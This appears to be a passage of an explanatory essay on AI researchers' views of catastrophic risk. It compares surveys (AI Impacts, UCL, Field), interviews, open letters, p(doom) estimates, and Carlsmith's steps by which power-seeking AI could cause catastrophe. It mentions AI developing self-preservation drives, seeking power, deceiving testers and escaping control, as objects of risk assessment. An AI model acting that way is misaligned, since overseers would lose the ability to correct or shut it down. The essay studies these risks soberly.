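These examples show that insiders overreach. To show that insiders are less reliable than outsiders, Ball would have to compare how both groups answer the same questions, and outsiders overreach too. The Hedgehog Review's *Lessons of Babel* (2025) calls it puzzling that so many AI prophets are unfamiliar with the technology, and cites Yuval Noah Harari, a best-selling author who trained as a military historian.

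Insiders and academics have explained why they distrust each other's judgement. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so in the past, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mostly because it would speed up all the others. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. The researchers disagreed more about how hard this would be. Those at the companies mostly saw a clear path from coding assistants to automated researchers, while academics more often expected that a conceptual breakthrough would have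 to come first.

A former employee of a frontier company attributed the difference to experience, saying that people inside remember what the models were like two and four years earlier, as well as the sceptical arguments of the time, which "just turned out to be false". A professor, by contrast, described scepticism as part of academic culture, and a PhD student said that anyone who raises the subject of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If such derision is common, academics' silence is weak evidence that they have considered the danger and dismissed it.

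There were also reasons to distrust the insiders. Some company researchers said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, which makes agreement among colleagues there weaker evidence that they are right. More sceptical participants added that investors reward companies for big promises, while reviewers penalise academics for making them.

The figure of 20 out of 25 comes from interviews, not a poll of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most did not take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects like "intelligence explosion" and ten through their own contacts and other participants' recommendations. They don't claim a consensus, and the interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the totals.

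Events since then have shown that the insiders were right to expect rapid progress. About a year after a PhD student doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking research ideas, an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem. This doesn't fully answer the student, because a proof is easier to check than a research plan, and the student also worried that nobody can tell in advance which idea will turn out to be groundbreaking.

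Being right about the pace of progress does not make someone right about extinction. Marcus's treatment of Coxon is more helpful on this point than Ball's because it separates what Coxon "is in a position to speak to" from what is outside his expertise. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon spent his three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He could therefore describe how the companies train their models and what his colleagues say about the danger, although Marcus cautions that presumably not all of them hold such views. Hubinger then confirmed that part. But no one would learn from pre-training research how an AI system could kill every human by 2030, or whether an army could stop it.

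### Are safety specialists the best judges?

Safety researchers study AI's dangers full time, so they seem the obvious people to ask. Sceptics reply that many of them chose the field because they were already worried.

The objection that AI safety researchers chose their field because they already believed AI was dangerous is weaker than it looks, because people in every field chose it for some reason. Few astrologers doubt astrology and few volcanologists doubt that volcanoes are dangerous, but volcanologists are credible because outsiders can see an eruption for themselves. Safety researchers can offer similar evidence when they show that a model has deceived its testers or broken into a computer, but not when they estimate a 25% chance of catastrophe.

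Selection can still badly distort a count of specialists' opinions. Suppose 1,000 computer scientists study the case for extinction and 50 find it convincing. If half of those 50 go into safety research, along with 2% of the others, the field will have 44 members, 25 of them convinced. A survey of the field would then find that most specialists accept an argument that failed to convince 95% of the people who studied it. Selection skews opinion the other way at AI companies if people who think the work is reckless refuse to join or, like Coxon, leave.

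*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts about what they knew as well as what they believed. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The abstract understates the experts' familiarity with the term by mistakenly giving 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.

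Their opinions fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think it would have no goals of its own, people could always switch it off, and talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. The table shows average agreement with four of the nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

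| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three groups largely agreed that AI would try to preserve itself. They disagreed much more about whether people could switch it off anyway, which depends partly on security and institutions. The industry respondents were the most likely to call the risks overstated, which doesn't fit the idea that people who work in AI are more alarmed about it. But probably few of them worked at frontier companies, since the survey was open to anyone with a year's experience in machine learning.

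The safety column needs particular caution. Each of the safety researchers' nine published averages matches a whole number divided by seven, so they almost certainly come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was also a fellow.

Field found that people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. He suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites him as showing that disagreement among experts "follows partly" from their exposure to safety ideas.

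The survey can't show that unfamiliarity with AI safety makes people less worried. Worried people may read more about safety because they are worried, and the fellowship alone could produce the correlation, since its members both knew the vocabulary and feared the danger. People can also know an idea without its name. About half of the respondents expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation, though most didn't know the term for it. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could equally conclude that alarm comes from not knowing how AI works.

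Even if reading about AI safety did make people more worried, that wouldn't mean they were right to worry, because reading a lot about something, such as astrology, might make people believe in it even if it's false.

Field also tested whether reading could change respondents' opinions by giving each of them one of four short texts at random, including an extract by Stuart Russell about alignment and a Wired article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly moved, and he found no significant difference between the texts. This doesn't support the idea that experts would worry if they knew the arguments, but it doesn't refute it either, because the reading took only about five minutes and only 87 people gave their opinions again afterwards, roughly 22 for each text.

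A survey from February 2026 covered only people already committed to the subject. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nobody answered less than 5%. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million has little reason to attend such a meeting, so the absence of low answers is not evidence that low estimates are wrong.

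The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserved attention. One critic complained that they had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented the results as a consensus among the field's leaders. A defender of the survey replied that many attendees had probably filled it in before reading the memos, which would answer the complaint about the memos but not the one about who was invited.

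The 25% is also not an estimate of the chance of extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose control, and added that such a future might not be bad.

Some of the answers are hard to explain as self-interest. Asked to choose up to three areas that most needed more resources, only 15% of respondents chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of a misaligned AI taking over, though this came mainly from people who expected human-level AI after 2032.

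They also disagreed about the danger far more than astronomers disagree about the next eclipse. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, even though they had read much of the same literature and the organisers had chosen them for their knowledge of the subject.

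## What surveys of AI researchers find and why the figures conflict

Most AI researchers don't specialise in the dangers of AI. Two teams have surveyed thousands of them, and the results seem to contradict each other. In a 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something about as bad, at roughly 5%. In a 2024 survey, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. People tend to quote the 5% if they are alarmed about AI and the 3% if they think the alarm is hype.

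Both figures can be true of the same people. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and is nearly certain that it will fill the next election with fake videos, because she has already seen some. She answers "5%" when a survey team asks for the probability of extinction, and "fake videos" when the team asks what worries her most. If every AI researcher were like her, the median probability of extinction would be 5% and nobody would name extinction as their greatest worry.

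People often worry most about what is likely and close, which may be why a researcher worries more about fake videos than about a one in twenty chance of everyone dying. Perhaps her priorities are wrong, since that chance seems worse than any number of fake videos, but neither survey team asked what researchers ought to worry about.

### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

The 5% comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research organisation whose surveys Katja Grace has led since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round. The team looked for everyone who had published at any of six leading AI research venues in 2022, and emailed all 20,066 addresses they found. About 1,600 addresses didn't work. Of the other 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered.

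The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes. In a trial on a tenth of the addresses, the team offered half of the people $50. Those people responded much more often, so the team offered it to everyone else.

Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, but nearly everyone answered two about catastrophe. For one, respondents had to assume that there will some day be machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each person got one of three versions.

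| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines can do every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| People's inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |

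The median in the bottom row, for extinction caused by losing control of AI, is twice the median for extinction caused by AI advances of any kind. This is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together.

Round numbers probably explain this. Most people answer this kind of question with 1%, 5% or 10%, and hardly anyone writes 7%, so the median can't move gradually. It is 5% if slightly fewer than half of the respondents say 10% or more, and 10% if slightly more than half do. Here the share was 47% for one version of the question and 51% for the other, a difference that could easily be chance, since the two versions went to different people. A headline saying that researchers think loss of control is twice as likely as extinction from all causes would be based on a difference of about four respondents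 in every hundred.

The mean answer for an extremely bad outcome was 9%, while the median was 5%. A minority gave very high probabilities, which raised the mean but had little effect on the median, the middle answer. A writer who wants a bigger or smaller number can therefore choose between the two without misquoting anybody.

Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. While 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

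Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, came top, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe came seventh by the share who chose "extreme". Supporters of the warnings cite this survey for its 5% figure, but it also shows that researchers were more concerned about deepfakes than about this kind of catastrophe. The ratings don't show why, because a scenario can deserve concern for being likely or for being terrible.

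Sceptics can cite other results. Of those asked, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Respondents also judged how likely it was that some of the leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance, and a prominent argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on that behaviour. However, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

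### Two dates for almost the same event

The survey's estimates of timing are a good reason not to rely heavily on any single number from it. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same thing for every occupation, and their answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

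A job is made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. The forecast dates for the two should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, and Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. They mention two differences between the questions. Only the people who answered about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who answered about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Imagining that job might well make full automation seem further off.

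A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until machines would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reaching a milestone. The other half gave the probability that machines would reach it within a fixed number of years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. Respondents were assigned to the formats at random, so the two groups didn't differ systematically in what they knew about AI.

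The extinction answers look stable by comparison, with medians of 5% or 10% in all four rows of the table, but respondents gave them all as percentages. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages.

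Grace replied to this in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a post about criticisms of the survey. She argues that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, even though they have presumably come across other examples of rare events by now.

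This is a good answer to the idea that people write "5%" when they mean a tiny probability, but a weaker one to the possibility that they had no number in mind. Some people may write "5%" just to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". If so, a different question format would get a different number from them, and neither number would be what they really believe.

The 2023 figures are out of date, because respondents answered before nearly everything that people now argue about, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Such opinions can also change fast. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics,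 but an OpenAI model has since solved such a problem.

The mean probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% over the same period, even though their timelines shortened. The median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. A different team surveyed researchers from two of the same conferences in 2019 and got a median of 2%.

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024. In June 2026 its website still listed the results as "coming soon".

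### The people who didn't answer

Only 15% of the people who received the AI Impacts survey invitation took part, and the other 85% may think differently. Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share for the whole group could range from about 9%, if no nonrespondents would have given that answer, to about 94%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, but ruling them out takes evidence about the nonrespondents.

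Low response rates are common in surveys. Field's survey of AI experts, for example, got answers from about 10% of the people he emailed. A low rate doesn't bias a survey unless people's decision to take part depends on their views about the subject, or on something connected with those views.

Some of the criticisms that Grace answers rest on misreadings. For example, only 655 people gave a probability of extinction within 100 years because the other three quarters of the respondents received one of two other versions of the question. The low count can look like a refusal to answer, but people skipped very few of the questions they saw, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end.

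The more serious worry is that people who fear AI are more willing to fill in a survey about it. Grace thinks this is true of safety researchers but that there are too few of them to matter, since only 10% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. She also looked separately at respondents who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little", who probably didn't take part in order to promote the subject. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

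That is strong evidence that campaigners didn't produce the 5%. It also somewhat weakens the case for citing the 5% as expert opinion, because people who admit to having barely considered the question gave the same median as everyone else. They know a lot about machine learning, but their estimate of the risk may be little more than a first impression.

For a more direct check, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. People whose work had at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. Seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes, so the shortage of highly cited researchers may not have distorted the median much. But the shortage of industry researchers makes the survey a poor guide to what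 people inside the AI companies think, and their warnings started the quarrel of September 2026.

The opposite bias is also possible, since some researchers may refuse to take part because they dislike such surveys. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link for explaining why. Twelve used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve people out of tens of thousands is too few to estimate how common such refusals are.

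Open Philanthropy paid for the survey together with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports work on AI catastrophe. Grace says her team has little reason to please anyone because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce more. The spending counts in her favour. The easy funding counts for less, because money may be easy to find partly for researchers whose results the donors like. The team also registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised answers, which matters more because it lets readers check for tampering.

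Grace considers the forecasts unreliable. She thinks their main value is in refuting the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She also concedes that the survey can't separate extinction from other permanent disasters, and that some evidence suggests literal extinction makes up a small share of the risk, since several respondents wrote about other outcomes when given the chance. "Researchers put the chance of human extinction at 5%" therefore misquotes the survey, because the 5% also covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

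### The University College London survey of 2024

The 3% figure comes from a team at University College London (UCL) that studies science and technology in society. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to how AI Impacts asks its questions. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, hides how uncertain they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

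In June and July 2024, a research team emailed a questionnaire to 99,516 people, chosen at random from those with AI papers in a large online archive of preprints. One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", let them answer in their own words. The team received 3,718 answers that weren't blank. One member sorted a tenth of these into categories, the others helped to refine the scheme, and the team then sorted the rest by hand. The final scheme has 51 categories, and each answer could go into as many as three.

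| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The table leaves out 38 smaller or vaguer categories. More researchers named hype than existential risk.

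O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase borrowed from Narayanan and Kapoor, and worry mainly about how people will use it. O'Donovan's team calls the 3% a corrective to AI safety research's focus on distant and speculative risks. Karanam, a member of the team, went further in the title of an article for a wider audience, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

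The survey shows that few researchers worry about existential risk more than about anything else, but this doesn't tell us how many worry about it at all. Only 4.0% of the open answers were about privacy, yet when the same researchers could tick as many harms as they liked on a list, the use of people's data without consent was among the three they chose most often. The 3.4% figure for existential risk is therefore also compatible with widespread concern about extinction.

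The figure also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. It used 51 categories, so every share is small, and even the most common worry got only 10.6%. Answers about humanity's loss of control could have been put under existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety or disempowerment. For example, the team counted an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as disempowerment and not as existential risk, although the AI Impacts questions cover both. Together the five categories come to 12%, but that overestimates existential worry because some answers have more than one label and some answers about alignment concern ordinary mistakes. The comparable figure lies somewhere between 3.4% and 12%.

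It would be a mistake to go further and count the top category as hidden fear of catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues illustrate malicious use with an answer from someone who says they aren't worried about a superintelligence going rogue, only about people using much stupider AI for their own benefit.

The AI Impacts team raised the idea of extinction and asked researchers to put numbers on it, whereas the UCL team asked an open question and recorded what came to mind. An open question is useful for learning what occupies researchers from day to day. But the answers reveal little about how likely researchers think a danger is, because people can believe in a danger for years without often thinking about it.

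The two teams also asked different people. The UCL sample includes social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who use it as a tool, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. About a quarter said their job did not mostly involve AI. The AI Impacts sample comes from the main venues for machine learning.

The two surveys' response rates are hard to compare because each team counts differently. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL report 7.6%, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. Grace puts that survey's rate at 4%, counting only the 4,260 people in the final analysis, and complains that the team excluded 20% of the completed surveys, apparently because those people hadn't ticked the consent form. Measured in the same way, about 13% of the people AI Impacts wrote to finished its survey, compared with 5% for UCL. UCL offered no payment and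 acknowledges that people who like answering such questions probably aren't typical of the field.

Researchers' expectations about the technology explain part of the disagreement over its dangers. Of the UCL respondents, 51% thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). The great majority in both groups named something else.

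O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on harms that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. The survey can't support this, because the team itself argues that AI researchers have no special ability to foresee a catastrophe. If that is right, it is not very reassuring that few of them rank catastrophe as their top concern.

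Other surveys have also produced different headlines that could reflect one person's consistent views. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". The researcher who fears fake videos and puts the chance of extinction at 5% could have disagreed with the statement about nuclear war because she considers 5% too low to call plausible, and could have called herself optimistic because a 95% chance of avoiding extinction sounds good to her.

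### Do researchers want to slow down?

In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. At first sight, this is a big change from the earlier surveys.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. A slower rate was chosen by 35%, including 5% who chose a much slower one, while 27% chose the current rate and 39% a faster one. A year later, four in ten respondents to UCL's survey disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025).

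These results don't show that opinion turned against fast AI development between 2023 and 2024, because someone who is happy with the current rate could still disagree with the "as quickly as possible" in the UCL statement.

Similarly, the phrase "slowing or stopping" groups researchers who would like a few extra months for testing with those who want a permanent ban. The word "frontier" also matters, because someone who wants to halt the most powerful general models could still want to speed up AI for medical scans, and might have chosen "somewhat faster" in 2023.

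Opinion may have changed by November 2026, since the break-ins, the mathematical proof and the laboratory heads' calls for a slowdown gave researchers good reasons to reconsider. But "more than half of those questioned" describes only the people who answered, and it could refer to a survey of everyone who published at a leading conference or to one sent round by a campaign. To apply the figure to AI researchers in general, a reader would need to know the exact question, the list from which the organisers chose people, and how many people did not respond. Without those details, the figure is weaker evidence about the field than the AI Impacts results from three years earlier.

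### Open letters and panels of five

The AI Impacts survey underrepresents industry researchers, and most respondents to the UCL survey work at universities, so neither provides much evidence about opinion inside the frontier companies. Some open letters come from people at those companies, but only those who agree with a letter sign it.

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared online as a statement from 1,171 employees. The share who signed depends on how many employees saw the statement and could have signed it, which the list of names doesn't show. The signatories would be a 12% minority if that number were 10,000, but a 59% majority if it were 2,000.

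A signature also shows that someone agrees with a text, not how likely they think a catastrophe is, and people sign for different reasons. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Laura Weidinger wrote about making sure the technology serves the public interest. Either could have signed with a p(doom) of 1% or 50%. The request also tends to get stronger as people repeat it. Tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research became a "slowdown plan" in the headline of Nolan's article, though the article itself is more careful.

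A signed letter is better evidence than an anonymous survey that particular people take a danger seriously. A chief scientist who signs one can't easily deny it later and has to defend it to colleagues and investors, whereas an anonymous respondent can give any probability without having to defend it. A survey is better evidence of how common the view is.

News outlets also like to ask five experts a question such as "Is AI an existential risk?" and report how many said yes and no. If three of the five said no, that result would be compatible with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the field saying no, even if the editors had picked the five at random from all AI researchers. In practice, editors look for people who write clearly, answer emails quickly and disagree with one another, because disagreement makes an article more interesting.

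More experts would narrow that range, and they might also learn from each other. In a Delphi study, such as the 2026 one with 272 experts that MIT Sloan describes, participants answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing what the others think. The five experts in a newspaper article usually don't see each other's answers before publication. But they each get a few paragraphs to explain their reasons, which the 2,778 people who answered with a percentage could not do, and studying those reasons is more useful to a reader than counting how many experts agree.

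## What a probability of catastrophe means and how estimates are combined

When a researcher puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%, the number describes how strongly they expect it, given what they know. Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can check the estimate by counting how often it occurs. By contrast, if an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the 40% chance of drawing a white ball is a fact about the urn that anyone can check by drawing balls repeatedly.

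A choice between two lottery tickets defines a person's probability more exactly. One ticket pays $100 if people land on Mars by 2050. The other pays $100 on the same date if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is white. If the person would be equally happy with either ticket when 45 of the balls are white, their probability for the Mars landing is 45%. Nobody could collect a payout on human extinction, so the choice in that case has to be hypothetical.

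The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that some such estimates can still be better than others. Good forecasters are well calibrated, so events they call 17% likely happen about 17% of the time. A single forecast can't show whether someone is well calibrated, but a few hundred can.

Alexander also points out that the same number can rest on very different amounts of knowledge. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that someone has bent in an unknown direction. He says that listeners who want to know how much evidence lies behind a number should ask, but readers of a survey can't ask the respondents.

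He adds that a person who knew nothing about AI should say 50%. That answer depends on how the person lists the possibilities. Someone who splits them evenly between "extinction" and "no extinction" would give extinction 50%, but someone who splits them evenly among "extinction", "survival without control" and "survival with control" would give it about 33%. There is no neutral number to start from, and some of the disagreement between experts may come from their different starting numbers.

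### What a p(doom) has to specify

A p(doom) means little until the speaker says which outcome it covers, by what date, and under what conditions.

There is no agreed threshold for "catastrophic" harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the word for risks that affect about a tenth of the world's population. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, gives as examples more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, so an AI accident that expensive would count. In 18 of 24 areas of risk, the experts in that study put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more. Hinton's 10% is for everyone dying, so the two figures are estimates of different things.

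A journalist could honestly report the same group's estimate of catastrophic AI risk as 1%, 2.4% or 6%, depending on the dates and conditions used. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, questioned a group of superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Joseph Carlsmith, whose research prompted the project, published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 1%. It put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200 at 6%, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The group thought AGI had only a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, so the 6% contributes 0.4 × 6%, or 2.4%, to the overall risk.

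An audience at Harvard answered the AI Impacts question on extinction or similar disempowerment with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Someone who expects governments to step in could, without contradiction, give a high answer with the word and a low one without it. The added word can't explain the whole gap, because people who attend an event about AI risk are self-selected, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did.

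### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore all such probabilities. They don't mind forecasters publishing them or companies using them. But they think that a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the release of open models, owes those people an explanation, and that nobody can explain a p(doom). They consider three ways to justify a probability and reject each one for AI.

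The usual way to estimate a probability is to count how often something happened in similar past cases. A car insurer, for example, prices a policy by looking at accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city. Statisticians call such a group of past cases a reference class. People have proposed several for AI catastrophe, including extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build a superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

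A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to estimate how often large ones occur. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. No tested theory connects the size of an AI model, or anything else about it, to the chance that it escapes human control.

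That leaves personal judgement, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster's good record on elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and that ordinary scoring can't detect when someone exaggerates tiny risks.

They support the last point with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows them too but never says less than 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, F's average lead is roughly 0.01², or one ten-thousandth. Luck affects the scores far more than that, so an examiner would need about a hundred million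 forecasts (1/0.01⁴) to be confident that F was better. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the examiner would need about a trillion.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose an examiner gives G 1,000 unconnected events that each have a true chance of one in a million. G says 1% every time, so G expects about ten to happen. Almost certainly none will. If G's figures were correct, the chance of none happening would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. So an examiner can catch people who exaggerate small risks by testing them only on small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger objection is that the examiner would still have to assume that skill at forecasting dam failures and plane crashes carries over to AI.

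Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and within the safety community a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Logarithmic scoring also discourages very low estimates, because a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty. They deliberately leave out reasons why people might guess too low, saying that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict others. That rule is defensible in politics, but it isn't evidence of whether the estimates are too high or too low.

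A reader commenting on the essay asked whether uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but they have no reference class or tested theory for that claim either.

Another reader pointed out that a low p(doom) doesn't mean efforts to prevent doom are unnecessary if the estimate already takes those efforts into account. Better data wouldn't solve this problem. If astronomers were sure they could deflect any asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but people would still need to deflect asteroids. Forecasters can estimate the asteroid risk without deflection, but it is hard to say what AI development without any safety work would look like, since companies want their products to follow instructions.

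### Refusing to give a number

A common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. A legislator who votes against a precaution because the danger is "negligible" has judged its probability to be below some threshold without stating the threshold. Alexander thinks words are worse than numbers, because "unlikely" can mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might plan quite differently for a 5% risk than for a 25% risk.

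A probability can show how far apart two views are more clearly than an adjective can, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay contains an example. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic, which puts their threshold at roughly 0.015%.

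This reply justifies stating beliefs as numbers, but it doesn't show that the numbers are accurate, and a policy-maker needs accuracy more than clarity. Actions also reveal less about beliefs than the reply implies. A legislator who opposes an expensive precaution would vote the same way whether they put the risk at 0.5% or at one in a billion. And nobody needs to choose a number to support a policy that would be worth having at any plausible level of risk.

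### Carlsmith's six steps

Splitting an estimate into parts also makes it easier to examine. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks one route to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps have happened. The superforecasters later did the same.

| Step, assuming all earlier steps | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
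| By 2070, people can build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| A version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
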